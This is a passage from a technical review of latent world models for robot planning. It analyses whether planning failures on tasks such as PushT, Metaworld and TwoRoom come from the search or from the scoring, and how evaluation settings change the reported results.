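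Min and colleagues don't identify why the two studies disagree, but the source of the candidates may be the reason. LeWM's search optimised the candidates to lower LeWM's own predicted cost, so its predicted outcomes probably cluster around the goal, while the real outcomes are still some way off. A cluster centred on the goal gives no direction to move in, and restoring the real average brings the direction back. The search didn't optimise the candidates against the other four models' errors, so those models would have less to gain from restoring the average. Repeating the 16-way comparison with each model's own candidates would test this explanation.

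The sizes of the two parts also depend on the pool. With four varied action sequences per start, the action part made up between 49% and 76% of the error in the same four models, and was the larger part in 15 of 16 combinations. Late in a search, the candidates resemble each other, so their errors are mostly shared.

### How training can shrink the differences between actions

Ordinary training doesn't necessarily repair the action part. Let g be the size of the predicted differences divided by the size of the real ones, and c the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way. Relative to the size of the real differences, the action error is then

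Q = 1 + g² − 2gc

For a fixed c above zero, Q is smallest when g = c. If the model gets the sizes right but the directions mostly wrong, say g = 1 and c = 0.3, then Q is 1.4. Shrinking every predicted difference to 30% of its size lowers this squared error to 0.91, although the model has learned nothing more about which action does what.

Min and colleagues saw this on PushT. Training LeWM's predictor further with the ordinary squared error reduced g from 0.71 to 0.25 at 20 predictor steps, without clearly changing the directions. Another of their training objectives lowered the total error at that distance even though the action part increased, because the shared part fell by more.

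Predicting the right direction matters for real models. DreamerV3 on PushT predicted differences of almost exactly the right size (g = 1.003), but their directions matched poorly (c = 0.33), and its Q of 1.34 is worse than predicting no difference. The model was using the action, since its error rose by 20% when Min and colleagues replaced the action with an average one. In the repair experiment, inserting the right pattern of differences worked better than only scaling them to the right size in all twelve combinations outside Cube.

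### Following one physical quantity

Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tested differences between actions on a single physical quantity. The main task is Cheetah, in which a simulated two-legged body runs, and the quantity is the speed of its torso five simulator steps later. The audit has three stages:

1. Fit a linear readout that estimates torso speed from the encodings of real images, and check it on new ones.
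2. From the same start, execute different actions in the simulator, and check that the readout detects the resulting difference in speed from the encodings of the real endpoints.
3. Apply the same readout to the model's predicted endpoints and compare the predicted difference with the real one.

The third stage counts only if the first two succeed. Otherwise a bad score might come from an encoder that never contained the speed.

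Three LeWM models passed both checks but were bad at predicting the differences that actions make. Their R² on these differences was between −6.3 and −3.4, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is the score for predicting that the actions make no difference. A check on the whole latent state would have missed this failure, because the predicted change in that state pointed in roughly the right direction, with a cosine of 0.85 to 0.89. But the small part of the change that determines speed was almost unrelated to the real effect and about twice as large.

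The second-stage result was marginal, since the readout recovered only 13% to 20% of the variation in the real differences. The extreme scores also didn't hold for other models. Five PreJEPA models predicted almost no difference between actions, scoring about 0 to 0.06, while the encodings of real endpoints scored 0.39. On Finger Spin, a task in which a finger spins a hinged body, one LeWM model scored −0.87 and two others scored 0.29 and 0.37, while real endpoints scored 0.73 to 0.79. Every model that reached the third stage in these tests did worse than its own encoder, but the size of the gap varied with the model, the task and the random seed.

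Vakalis also ran a cruder test on Cheetah that scores the predicted values of several physical quantities without comparing actions. LeWM had an error of 0.38 on it, against 0.84 for TD-MPC2. The same kind of model therefore did well on this test but very badly on the one that compares actions. A possible explanation, based on the error split, is that most of what happens in the next few steps is the same whichever action the agent takes, and a model can predict that part correctly while misjudging the effect of the action.

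### Replacing the goal cost

The remaining swap changes only how the planner scores the two networks' output. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) did this with LeWM on TwoRoom. In Singh's reproduction of the model, the planner reached 94% of goals 25 steps away and 26% of goals 100 steps away.

Neither the predictor nor the encoder limited the planner's performance. After 75 simulator steps, the predictor's error was 19% of the error from assuming that nothing moves, and the planner looks only 25 steps ahead. A linear readout recovered the dot's position from the latent state almost perfectly (R² of 0.99), so the encoder had kept that information.

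The problem is that latent distance stops tracking true distance when positions are far apart. Singh encoded pairs of positions and compared the two distances. The average latent distance was 15.9 for pairs less than 20 units apart, 20.0 at 60 to 80 units, 20.7 at 100 to 120, and 19.9 beyond 150. A dot 80 units from its goal and one 200 units away therefore get nearly the same cost, and moving away from the goal can even lower the cost. Of the 37 failed attempts at the distant goals, 26 ended farther from the goal than they began.

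Singh doesn't explain the plateau, but its height suggests a reason. LeWM's training pushes embeddings toward a 192-dimensional Gaussian, in which two unrelated points lie about √(2 × 192) ≈ 19.6 apart. Beyond a short range, then, LeWM seems to embed two positions as if they were unrelated. This helps prevent collapse but makes the distance between embeddings a poor measure of distance to the goal.

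Singh tried two other costs without retraining the encoder or the predictor. The first decodes the dot's position and measures ordinary distance. The second uses a small network trained, without position data, to predict how many steps separate two frames from the same recording. The table gives success over 50 attempts for Singh's reproduction and for the weights that Maes and colleagues released.

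| Goal cost | Reproduction, 25 steps | Reproduction, 100 steps | Released weights, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent distance | 94% | 26% | 14% |
| Decoded position | 92% | 88% | 70% |
| Learned number of steps | 98% | 98% | 34% |

In the reproduction, the learned cost fixed nearly every failure. Planning worked better with it than with the decoded position, even though its correlation with straight-line distance was lower (0.82 against 0.99). This is probably because the learned cost reflects the wall. For pairs of positions the same distance apart, it was 24% higher when the wall stood between them, while the latent distance was 4% lower.

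On the released weights the order reverses, because the learned cost depends on the predictor too. Singh first trained the cost on encodings of real frames, but the planner applies it to predicted states. This mismatch raised the cost's error by only 3% in the reproduction, but by 74% on the released weights, whose predictor is less accurate. Training on predicted states as well cut the increase to 11%, and the table's 34% includes this fix. Faults in the cost and the predictor can be hard to repair separately, even when the diagnosis is clear.

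Singh also compared four versions of the model. Versions whose latent distance tracked true distance better reached more of the distant goals, with success rates ranging from 14% to 80%. Singh adds that success rose as one-step prediction got worse, but among the three versions with a published prediction error, the one with the middle error had the lowest success rate. These results come from one simple environment, with one training run per version.

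### Learning to choose among the candidates

D-JEPA keeps the planner's distance formula but replaces its choice of plan. A small network takes in all the candidate plans together, along with each world model's ranking of them, and adjusts the ranking slightly. Liu, Wu and colleagues trained it on plans they had run in the simulator, labelled by whether they worked. On 256 PushT starts chosen to be hard to decide, D-JEPA succeeded 87.9% of the time, against 83.6% for LeWM's choice from the same candidates.

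The network was trained on a T, an L, a Z and a plus sign, then used to choose plans for three new block shapes, an I, a small T and a square. With the usual cost, the chosen plan worked 28.3% of the time. Combining the rankings by image and by the agent's own position, with fitted weights and no network, raised this to 44.7% without changing the world model. The full method reached 53.7%.

These gains show a scoring failure, since the pool contained working plans that the original score didn't select. They don't show whether the encoder, the predictor or the goal cost caused the failure, because a re-ranker trained on outcomes can compensate for errors in any of them. Gains from training-time fixes don't identify the cause either. With PhyLatent, Zeng and colleagues added penalties to LeWM that make the latent state reflect physical differences and the effects of actions, and success on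 Cube rose from 69.7% to 81.7%. In their comparison, training the latent state to predict physical quantities recovered much of that gain without the other penalties.

### Which tests have left the training data

Most of these diagnoses come from conditions close to the ones the models trained on.

| Test | What was unfamiliar |
|---|---|
| True states for images (Nam and colleagues) | New combinations of familiar positions and actions |
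| Real outcomes for predictions, and the two error repairs (Min and colleagues) | Nothing except the starting positions |
| Effects of actions on one quantity (Vakalis) | Random actions in some tests, with mixed and inconclusive results |
| New goal cost (Singh) | Goals up to 100 steps away |
| Re-ranking (Liu, Wu and colleagues) | New block shapes |
| Replayed decisions (Zeng and colleagues) | Altered appearance in one case |

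D-JEPA also improved results under blur, noise, darkening and colour changes, from 56.6% to 73.1%, but its training data included all of these changes, so only the starting positions were new. Even the new starting positions in Min and colleagues' tests may come from episodes that the models saw in training.

Replaying a failed rollout with one factor changed can help locate the cause of a failure under shift. LeWM failed a Cube rollout in which only the colours and textures were different. Zeng and colleagues returned to the same physical state and restored the normal appearance for the first planning call only, and the rollout succeeded. The physics and the planner were the same both times, so the failure started with the image.

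A model's own uncertainty can also become unreliable once conditions change. Vakalis trained five copies of PreJEPA's predictor and checked whether their disagreement tracked the prediction error. The rank correlation was 0.68 when the actions resembled those of a trained policy and 0.03 when they were random.

Nobody in this group has run the matched-candidate test on a changed scene or a new goal, where it would be most useful. The test only needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state, which AnyGoal's tasks already have. On Avoid-T, for example, executing the planner's 300 candidates and encoding the results would show whether LeWM and DINO-WM fail because they mispredict where the pusher goes or because their distances barely change with the pusher's position.

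## Telling a failed search from a wrong score

Executing a planner's candidates shows whether its score ranks them correctly. If none of them works, ranking them better can't help, but we still need to know whether the score would have picked out a working plan if the search had found one. Jia and colleagues test this by scoring a plan they already know works. Machine-translation researchers do the same when they score a correct translation with the system's own model, to learn whether the search missed it or the model scored it too low.

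### Scoring a plan that is known to work

On PushT, the researchers take 30 steps of a demonstration, replay the actions from the same start, and use the final frame as the goal. The replayed actions therefore solve the task by construction. If the planner fails the task, they compute the goal cost of this known solution, c(ā), with the planner's own model and formula. They then compare it with the lowest cost among the candidates that the planner tried, the set C:

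- if c(ā) < min c(a) over all a in C, it is a search failure, because the planner would have chosen the known solution had it tried it;
- otherwise it is a scoring failure, because a candidate that the planner did try scores at least as well as a plan that works.

On the invented arm, the sequence (1.5, 1), then (1.5, 1), reaches the goal at a cost of 0. Of the three candidates, B had the lowest predicted cost, 0.25, so this is a search failure, even though the model was badly wrong about B. If the planner had also tried (2, 1), then (1, 1), the model would have predicted a cost of 0, but the motor would have stalled on the first move and the hand would have stopped two units short. The known solution would no longer have a lower cost than every candidate, so this would be a scoring failure.

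Jia and colleagues first checked the label on 64 PushT development tasks, 20 of which DINO-WM failed with the official CEM planner. For each plan, they recorded 900 of the 9,000 candidates, 300 each from rounds 1, 15 and 30, and executed them all in the simulator. Only three of the 20 failed tasks had a working plan among the 900, and these were the same three that the test labels as scoring failures. In the other 17, the known solution had a lower cost than every recorded candidate.

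Two more checks suggest that the search was at fault on PushT. None of the 20 re-rankers trained on the outcomes of the executed candidates chose better than the goal cost did. When the researchers added 100 randomly perturbed copies of the known solution to the planner's candidates, the unchanged goal cost picked a successful plan on 63 of the 64 tasks.

They ran the test in four simulated environments. For Wall, the known solution was a scripted path through the door. For Metaworld, it was the 30 steps of an expert's episode during which the object moves most. For RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, the known solutions came from human demonstrations of picking up a bottle. The two models tested in RoboCasa, a version of DINO-WM and the billion-parameter V-JEPA-2-AC, had trained on recordings of real robots.

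| Tasks | Model | Failures | Search | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT, 64 development tasks | DINO-WM | 20 | 17 | 3 |
| PushT, 96 official episodes | DINO-WM | 34 | 29 | 5 |
| PushT, 96 official episodes | JEPA-WM | 28 | 23 | 5 |
| Wall, 64 tasks | DINO-WM | 25 | 19 | 6 |
| Metaworld, 112 tasks | DINO-WM | 67 | 0 | 67 |
| Metaworld, 112 tasks | JEPA-WM | 85 | 0 | 85 |
| RoboCasa, 90 tasks | DINO-WM | 15 | 0 | 15 |
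| RoboCasa, 90 tasks | V-JEPA-2-AC | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The official PushT episodes come from trajectories that neither model had trained on, and the result on them matches the result on the development tasks. The Metaworld goals are within the planner's reach of 30 simulator steps, so the planner could in principle have represented every solution.

### What the label depends on

The label of search failure or scoring failure could change with a different known solution or a fuller record of the candidates. Jia and colleagues tested the effect of the known solution by replacing it with other successful plans. In each of the 20 failures on the PushT development tasks, most of the successful perturbed copies gave the original label. On Metaworld, replacing the known solution changed one label in 50. On RoboCasa, none of 739 successful alternatives turned a scoring failure into a search failure.

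On the PushT development tasks and on Wall, the researchers kept only the last round of candidates. Some of the failures labeled as search failures there could be scoring failures, because an earlier candidate may have scored better than the known solution. On the official PushT episodes, they compared the known solution with all 9,000 candidates, and comparing it with the last round alone gave the same labels. This makes large errors unlikely elsewhere but doesn't rule them out.

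Even a correct label supports only a narrow conclusion. A search failure means that the score would have selected one particular solution if the planner had tried it. A larger search may still not find that solution, and the model may still misjudge other plans, as it misjudges B on the arm. A scoring failure doesn't rule out a search problem, because the search may also have missed a second solution with a lower cost.

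### Metaworld's predictions

To find the cause of the scoring failures on Metaworld, Jia and colleagues compared the costs of predicted and real outcomes, as in the matched-candidate test. With DINO-WM, the candidate with the lowest predicted cost failed on 68 tasks, one more than the official planner's averaged plan did. Its real-outcome cost was higher than its predicted cost on all 68, by a median factor of 2.3. The median predicted cost was 0.32 for the lowest-cost candidates and 0.58 for the known solutions, whose real-outcome cost is zero.

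In one task, the arm has to open a door. The model predicted that the planner's chosen plan would swing the door open at a cost of 0.79, lower than the 1.00 it predicted for the known solution. In the simulator, the chosen plan left the door half open, at a real cost of 1.67.

The researchers also measured how well each cost separates successful plans from failed ones. The real-outcome cost had an AUROC of 0.94 and the predicted-outcome cost had 0.54, barely better than the 0.5 of random guessing. When they paired successful and failed plans for the same task, the real-outcome cost was lower for the successful plan in 98% of pairs, and the predicted-outcome cost was lower for it in 25%.

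A share well below half does not mean that the model ranks ordinary plans backwards, because the executed plans include those the planner chose for their low predicted costs. On 30 demonstration excerpts per task, which no search had optimised against the model, the predicted and real costs had a median rank correlation of 0.53. The model therefore ranks such plans moderately well but ranks the plans that its own search produces poorly.

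An attempt succeeds only if both the object and the hand end within 5 centimetres of their goals. DINO-WM's planner placed the object correctly on 80 of the 112 tasks but met both conditions on only 45, so in 35 of its 67 failures only the hand was out of place. For plans that differed only in the hand's final position, the cost computed from the real outcome ordered 99% of pairs correctly, compared with 34% for the cost computed from the predicted outcome.

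### The optimiser's curse

Jia and colleagues explain the two kinds of failure with one simple model of errors. Let r_i be the real-outcome cost of candidate i and ε_i the error in its predicted cost, so that

c_i = r_i + ε_i

The planner chooses the candidate with the lowest c, which we call k. Let b be the candidate with the lowest real cost. Since c_k ≤ c_b, it follows that

r_k − r_b ≤ ε_b − ε_k

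The real loss from choosing k is therefore at most the difference between two errors. If the errors average zero and have a typical size σ, the expected loss from choosing among N candidates is at most 2σ√(2 ln N). This limit is close to the earlier one of twice the largest error, and it grows slowly with N.

Errors that average zero over all candidates do not average zero for the winner, because the search selects for favourable mistakes. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. If all N candidates have the same real cost and their errors are independent and Gaussian, the model overrates the winner by about

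σ√(2 ln N)

With σ = 0.05, the formula gives about 0.17 for 300 candidates and 0.21 for 9,000, slightly above the exact averages of about 0.14 and 0.19.

Suppose a working plan has a real cost of 0.5 and every failing plan has a real cost of 1. The table shows the lowest predicted cost among the failing plans, calculated from the exact averages.

| Error size σ | Cheapest of 300 failing plans | Cheapest of 9,000 failing plans | Working plan |
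|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.5 on average |
| 0.2 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.5 on average |

With small errors, the planner chooses the working plan whenever it is among the candidates. A failure then means the search didn't find one, and trying more candidates makes finding one more likely. With the larger errors, the most overrated failing plan usually beats the working plan. Going from 300 to 9,000 candidates lowers the chosen plan's predicted cost from 0.42 to 0.23, but its real cost stays at 1. In this example, the usual diagnosis changes from a failed search to a wrong score when the gap between failing and working plans shrinks to about three times the error size with 300 candidates, or about four times with 9,000.

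An error that adds the same amount to every candidate's cost does not change their ranking, because it cancels in the difference ε_b − ε_k. A shared error in the latent state, which Min and colleagues measured, can still change the ranking because the goal cost squares distances. On the Metaworld demonstration excerpts, the part of the cost error that varied between candidates was about as large as the spread in their real costs (a median ratio of 0.86). In the made-up case, a ratio of that size is well within the range where scoring failures occur.

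The formula also predicts that a smaller search would reduce the overrating only slightly. Cutting the candidates per round from 300 to 30 reduces the Metaworld planner's total from 4,500 to 450, but lowers σ√(2 ln N) by only about 15%. When Jia and colleagues made this change on 28 development tasks, none of the failures became a search failure, and DINO-WM's planner solved 9 tasks instead of 13.

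These calculations assume that the candidates are fixed in advance, independently of the errors. CEM violates this because it samples each new round around the plans with the lowest predicted costs, which favours plans whose costs the model underestimates. Real errors also don't average to zero. Jia and colleagues prove the results only for the simple case and treat them as predictions to test on real planners.

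### Searching four times as hard

They repeated the PushT and Metaworld runs with 1,200 candidates per round instead of 300. For each task, they recorded how much the larger search changed the predicted and real costs of the final candidate with the lowest predicted cost. If errors are small, the two changes should be correlated. Before computing the real costs for the larger search, they predicted a rank correlation above 0.2 on PushT and below 0.2 on Metaworld.

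| | PushT, DINO-WM | PushT, JEPA-WM | Metaworld, DINO-WM | Metaworld, JEPA-WM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation of the two changes | 0.51 | 0.24 | −0.10 | −0.02 |
| Median real cost, 300 candidates | 0.170 | 0.112 | 0.628 | 0.664 |
| Median real cost, 1,200 candidates | 0.126 | 0.109 | 0.667 | 0.664 |
| Successes, 300 candidates | 62 of 96 | 68 of 96 | 45 of 112 | 27 of 112 |
| Successes, 1,200 candidates | 70 of 96 | 70 of 96 | 43 of 112 | 34 of 112 |

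All four predictions held. On Metaworld, the larger search found a plan with a lower predicted cost in 108 of the 112 tasks with either model, but the real costs didn't improve. The difference between the environments is clear for DINO-WM. For JEPA-WM, it has the expected sign but is small enough to be due to chance, as is the rise from 27 to 34 successes.

The label was less useful for predicting which individual failures a larger search would repair. Across both models on the official PushT episodes, the larger search repaired 16 of 52 search failures and 3 of 10 scoring failures, nearly the same rate.

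A larger CEM run also searches different regions, so Jia and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison in which the model chose from subsets of a fixed set of executed plans. On PushT, 73% of the development tasks had a successful plan among the 900 recorded candidates, and the model's choice succeeded on 69%, so scoring errors missed few of the available successes. On Metaworld, 95% of tasks had a successful plan among the 30 demonstration excerpts. Choosing by the cost of the real outcome selected a successful excerpt in 80% of tasks. Choosing by the cost of the predicted outcome did so in 50% with DINO-WM and 52% with JEPA-WM, compared with 45% for a random excerpt.

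This suggests not letting the model choose when most failures come from wrong scores. Averaging the actions of the 30 retrieved excerpts, without any model, solved 127 of 168 new Metaworld tasks, while the model's choice among the same excerpts solved at most 87. On PushT, using the model worked better. CEM solved about 80 of 96 episodes when its first round included retrieved excerpts (a warm start), while averaging solved 44. Averaging blurs the precise pushes that PushT needs. It also depends heavily on the retrieval method, which uses the hand's goal position. Without that position, averaging solved only 13 of the 168 Metaworld tasks.

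### Bounding the model's share with a better planner

The known-solution test classifies individual failures and needs a working plan for each task. Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, remove the need for a working plan by comparing planners. They define model error as the lowest failure rate achievable by any planner that uses only the world model, its goal cost and a fixed budget of predictions. Search error is the rest of the released planner's failure rate.

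Nobody can compute the lowest possible failure rate, but any better planner gives an upper limit on it. If the released planner fails in 20% of episodes and another planner in the same class fails in 8%, model error is at most 8 percentage points and search error is at least 12. A still better planner could only raise that minimum for search error.

When CEM samples actions, the better planner draws one action per predictor step and holds it for all five simulator steps. The official planner draws the five actions independently, so they largely cancel. If each has a standard deviation of 1, their average has a standard deviation of 1/√5, or about 0.45. In PushT's training data that average has a standard deviation of 0.89, because neighbouring actions are similar. The official planner's first round therefore seldom tries a sustained push as strong as those in the training data.

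Yin and colleagues compared the two planners on PushT, Wall and PointMaze, using DINO-WM, JEPA-WM and DDP-WM, a variant of DINO-WM with a different predictor. In each comparison, both planners used the same model, cost and number of predictions.

| Model | Episodes | Failures, released planner | Failures, held actions | Search error, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 450 | 28 | 10 | 64% |
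| DDP-WM | 450 | 36 | 18 | 50% |
| JEPA-WM | 288 | 71 | 33 | 54% |
| All | 1,188 | 135 | 61 | 55% |

Replacing the planner improved success in all nine combinations of model and task. At least 38% of the failures with the released planner were search errors (95% confidence). The share depends strongly on the task. Failures fell from 70 to 18 on the two navigation tasks, but only from 65 to 43 on PushT. Changing the planner could help more than changing the model. On Wall, replacing DINO-WM's predictor with DDP-WM's removed 2 of 13 failures, while replacing the planner removed 11.

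On PushT, many of these failures were near misses, like Metaworld's misplaced hands. In 18 of the released planner's 34 failures with JEPA-WM, the block ended at its goal and only the pusher was out of place. With held actions, five such failures remained, and the number of other failures stayed at 16.

The result holds only partly for four other models. Held actions raised success in 10 of 13 settings, left it unchanged in one and lowered it slightly in two. Only one change was clearly larger than chance, a rise from 137 to 147 successes out of 150 on a U-shaped maze. The 55% figure therefore applies only to the first three models, and the results for the other four mainly show that the new planner rarely does harm.

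Much of the gain depends on the size of the first random actions. When Yin and colleagues started the held-action planner at a standard deviation of 0.45, matching the official planner's averages, DDP-WM failed 44 times instead of 18. Giving the official planner a larger initial spread cut DDP-WM's failures from 36 to 14 but raised JEPA-WM's from 71 to 99, so no single setting suits every model.

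The two papers use similar terms for different quantities. On PushT, 82% of the official JEPA-WM planner's failures were labeled as search failures, while the planner comparison reports a search error of at least 38% for JEPA-WM. These figures don't conflict, because the second is a lower bound.

The known-solution test and Yin and colleagues' comparison of planners can classify the same failures differently. One experiment used a planner that executes the single sample the model scores best, whereas CEM executes an average. With held actions, this planner's PushT successes fell from 52 to 34 of 96. In the 24 tasks that Yin and colleagues examined, 35% of its five-step movements lay outside the range of the training data. The median predicted cost was 0.13, but the median real cost was 0.54. Because the model overrated these plans, the known-solution test would tend to label them as scoring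 failures. Yin and colleagues count the excess failures as search error because another planner with the same model avoids them.

The two definitions can also disagree when the score ranks a known solution first but no planner in the class can find it within its budget. This counts as a search failure under the known-solution test, but as model error under the planner bound, because no planner in the class avoids it. The known-solution test is more useful for deciding whether to trust the score, while the planner bound is more useful for checking whether a published comparison of models reflects differences between the models.

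### A perfect predictor with the same search

Another way to isolate the search is to remove the predictor's errors. In *IMWM*, Gao, Han and colleagues (2026) replaced LeWM's predictor with the real simulator, so the planner minimised the real-outcome cost directly. They kept the encoder, the latent distance to the goal, and CEM's budget of 300 candidates in each of 30 rounds, and ran 600 episodes per task.

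| Task | LeWM's predictor | Real simulator | Failures with the simulator | Failures with no working plan in either logged population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 87.7% | 85.5% | 87 | 86 |
| Cube | 66.2% | 76.8% | 139 | 127 |

A perfect predictor made no clear difference on TwoRoom and left nearly a quarter of the Cube episodes unsolved. In almost every failure, none of the candidate plans that the researchers logged at either of two planning calls reached the goal. They conclude that the search was the bottleneck.

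For these two tasks and this budget, the evidence is solid that prediction error did not cause the failures. The evidence that the search caused them is weaker, because the encoder and distance formula remained in place. Without a working plan among the candidates, we can't tell whether CEM never came near one or whether the latent distance steered it away. Min and colleagues found that on Cube, ranking LeWM's candidates by real-outcome cost barely matches ranking them by the cube's final distance from its goal. A search guided by such a cost could miss working plans however many candidates it tried.

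Gao and colleagues reply that the cost ranks plans well, because it put a successful plan first in at least 95.6% of the cases where the logged candidates included one. But 93% to 95% of the candidates in those cases were successful, so a random choice would have succeeded almost as often.

They also improved the search without changing the world model or its cost, by starting CEM from the most similar stored demonstration. Success rose from 66.2% to 88.3% on Cube and from 87.7% to 98.2% on TwoRoom, but fell from 83.2% to 64.8% on Reacher. The two gains are consistent with the original search having explored the wrong plans. The gains don't prove that the score was sound, because a search that starts near a working plan may stay there even if the score barely distinguishes the plans around it. Scoring the recorded demonstrations with the real-outcome cost, as in the known-solution test, would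 separate the two explanations.

Gao and colleagues also prove that a planner can fail with a perfect model and a perfect score. They imagine a cost that is zero inside a small ball of working plans and the same positive number everywhere else. Each candidate then reveals only whether it lies in the ball. With n candidates, m action numbers between 0 and 1, and a ball of radius ε, the chance of success is at most

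(n + 1) × c_m × ε^m

where c_m is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in m dimensions. With 9,000 candidates, ten action numbers and a radius of 0.2, this is about 0.2%. The proof describes a worst case with no slope to follow. Real goal costs usually fall as a plan gets closer to the goal, which is the only reason CEM works at all.

The simulator experiment leaves out PushT, the task that most other diagnoses rely on. The researchers couldn't restore its contact state correctly between trials, and their workaround changed the physics so much that the ordinary planner's success fell from 94% to 30%. The remaining tasks are one navigation task and one task with an object.

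### Making only the predictor worse

So far, the type of failure has varied with the environment, so search failures might be a property of PushT and Wall. Jia and colleagues tested this by keeping PushT, its tasks and its planner fixed and damaging the predictor by quantising it, which means storing its weights with fewer bits and so rounding them more coarsely. They measured the type of failure on 32 development tasks and the success of the warm-started planner on 96 new episodes.

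| Precision of the predictor | DINO-WM, share of failures due to scoring | JEPA-WM, share of failures due to scoring | DINO-WM, successes of 96 | JEPA-WM, successes of 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 22% | 33% | 86 | 85 |
| 6 bits | 80% | 0% | 57 | 85 |
| 5 bits | 90% | 38% | 44 | 86 |
| 4 bits | 91% | 73% | 6 | 67 |
| 3 bits | 100% | 100% | 0 | 1 |

Most failures were scoring failures once lower precision had degraded the predictor enough, which happened at 6 bits and below for DINO-WM and at 4 bits and below for JEPA-WM. The shares at full precision are based on only nine and six failures, so the small differences at the top of the table mean little. The overall change is far too large to be due to chance, and it shows that the type of failure depends on the combination of model, task and planner.

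The better remedy also changed with precision. Averaging the demonstration excerpts without a model solved 53 of the 96 episodes at every precision, while the warm-started planner did much better than this at full precision and much worse at 3 bits. The labels were also somewhat informative about individual failures. Of the 188 failures that exactly one of the two remedies repaired, the labels identified the right remedy in 151, compared with about 136 if they had been shuffled. The evidence is clear for DINO-WM but not for JEPA-WM alone. Comparing the two remedies' success rates led to the same choice as the labels in every setting, so the labels explain the choice but don't improve it.

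The experiment suggests that more search stops helping a model outside its training data as its predictions get worse. But it did not test new scenes, because the block, the physics and the goals all stayed familiar. Rounding the weights disturbs every prediction, while an unfamiliar scene may disturb only some, such as those for pushes at an unusual angle. The encoder also stayed intact, so the real-outcome cost remained as sound as before. An unfamiliar scene, such as one with a red block, could also mislead the encoder, and then even perfect predictions would give the wrong ranking.

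Running the known-solution test on new scenarios would take little extra work. In AnyGoal, the recorded actions between start and goal are a known solution if replaying them reaches the goal. Scoring them alongside the planner's candidates would show whether LeWM's failures on Avoid-T come from the search or the score.

The closest existing evidence comes from RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen in which two models trained on real robots were used for planning. All 25 of their failures were scoring failures. On separate development tasks, prediction error tended to grow as a candidate's actions moved away from the nearest demonstration. Jia and colleagues then trained both models further on half of the kitchen demonstrations, keeping the encoders fixed, and tested them on tasks from the other half. The official planner's successes rose from 75 to 82 of 90 with DINO-WM and from 80 to 84 with V-JEPA-2-AC,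 and all but one of the remaining failures were scoring failures. Standing still solves 69 of these tasks, because the object has to move more than a centimetre in only nine, so the gains are mostly in moving the hand to the right place.

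## How horizon and replanning settings change the result

Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, tested the released LeWM weights on TwoRoom under two published settings. The agent reached 84% of goals under the setting in the code's configuration file, which puts the goal 25 steps after the start and allows 50 steps. It reached 14% under the setting in the LeWM paper's appendix, which puts the goal 100 steps after the start and allows 150. Only the first setting reproduces the LeWM paper's reported score of about 87%.

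Horizon and replanning settings can reverse a ranking of models. Singh compared the released weights with two reproductions, one trained before Singh fixed several errors in the data pipeline and one trained after. The second column gives the prediction error divided by the error from assuming that nothing moves.

| Model | One-step error | Goal 25 steps away, 50 allowed | Goal 100 away, 50 allowed | Goal 100 away, 150 allowed |
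|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early reproduction | 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| Released weights | 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| Corrected reproduction | 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 26% |
| Random actions | – | 18% | 0% | 2% |

The early reproduction scores lowest of the three models at 25 steps and highest at 100. With 50 attempts per score, chance could explain the differences in the 25-step column, but not the early reproduction's lead in the other two columns. Only the early reproduction benefited much from the extra time, probably because its latent distance to the goal keeps increasing even far from the goal, so its planner moves toward the goal.

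The evaluator chooses how many steps ahead the planner predicts (H), how many of those steps it executes before planning again (K), and how many steps separate the start from the goal (D).

### When the goal lies beyond the rollout

Alrasheed and colleagues kept H at five control steps, each covering two simulator steps, and varied D. Their models combine a frozen encoder with a predictor trained on Metaworld. They first tested whether these models rank an expert's actions above random ones. From a point in a successful demonstration, the model predicts the outcome of the expert's next H steps and of 100 random sequences. Each sequence's score is the distance from its closest predicted state to the demonstration's frame D steps later.

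The table shows the percentage of random sequences that beat the expert's sequence, averaged over four tasks with doors and drawers. Random guessing would give 50%. Every cell uses the same predictor.

| Steps predicted (H) | Target 5 steps away | Target 10 steps away | Target 20 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 5.2 | 32.9 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 15.7 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

In the drawer-closing task, one of four, 75% of the random sequences beat the expert's at H = 5 and D = 20. None did at H = 20, partly because random sequences are easy to beat. When Alrasheed and colleagues replaced them with slightly altered copies of the expert's actions, about 12% of the copies beat the original at H = D = 20.

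The plannable range here is the largest tested D at which at most 10% of the random sequences win. With H = 5, this range is ten control steps for the DINOv2 and V-JEPA 2.1 encoders and five for V-JEPA 2, VideoMAEv2 and VideoPrism. An expert needs 16 to 53 control steps to complete the tasks. Using a predictor 81 times larger did not extend the range.

The best encoder depends on the test. DINOv2 did best when the robot planned towards distant targets, and V-JEPA 2.1 did best when targets were five steps away, so a comparison of encoders at one goal distance may not hold at another. DINOv2 came fourth of five in the test that used altered copies of the expert's actions.

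Success fell from 92% to 41% in the experiment that replaced the predictor with the real simulator. That experiment used moving targets, so at each step the planner aimed for the point D steps further along an expert's run of the same episode. At D = 20, the learned model's success rate was 40%, almost the same as the simulator's. This doesn't mean the learned model's predictions were perfect, because its planner measured distance between latent states, while the simulator's planner measured distance between true positions.

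A comparison on eight of the tasks, with targets 20 steps away, shows how much this matters:

| Predictions from | H = 5 | H = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned model | 16.9% | 36.9% |
| Real simulator | 3.8% | 55.0% |

With the short rollout, the simulator, which predicts perfectly, did worse than the learned model. It did better only when the rollout was long enough to reach the target. An evaluator who used only the short rollout could conclude that better predictions are useless, when those settings limited how much they could help.

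Alrasheed and colleagues kept the same V-JEPA 2.1 model and changed only how the planner used it. On the full set of sixteen tasks, the planner received an image of the completed task.

| Steps predicted | New observations | Target | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Only the first | Completed task | 23% |
| 5 | After every control step | Completed task | 30% |
| 30 | Only the first | Completed task | 36% |
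| 30, with a smaller search | After every control step | Completed task | 47% |
| 30 | After every control step | Completed task | 52% |
| 5 | After every control step | Five steps ahead on an expert's run | 76% |

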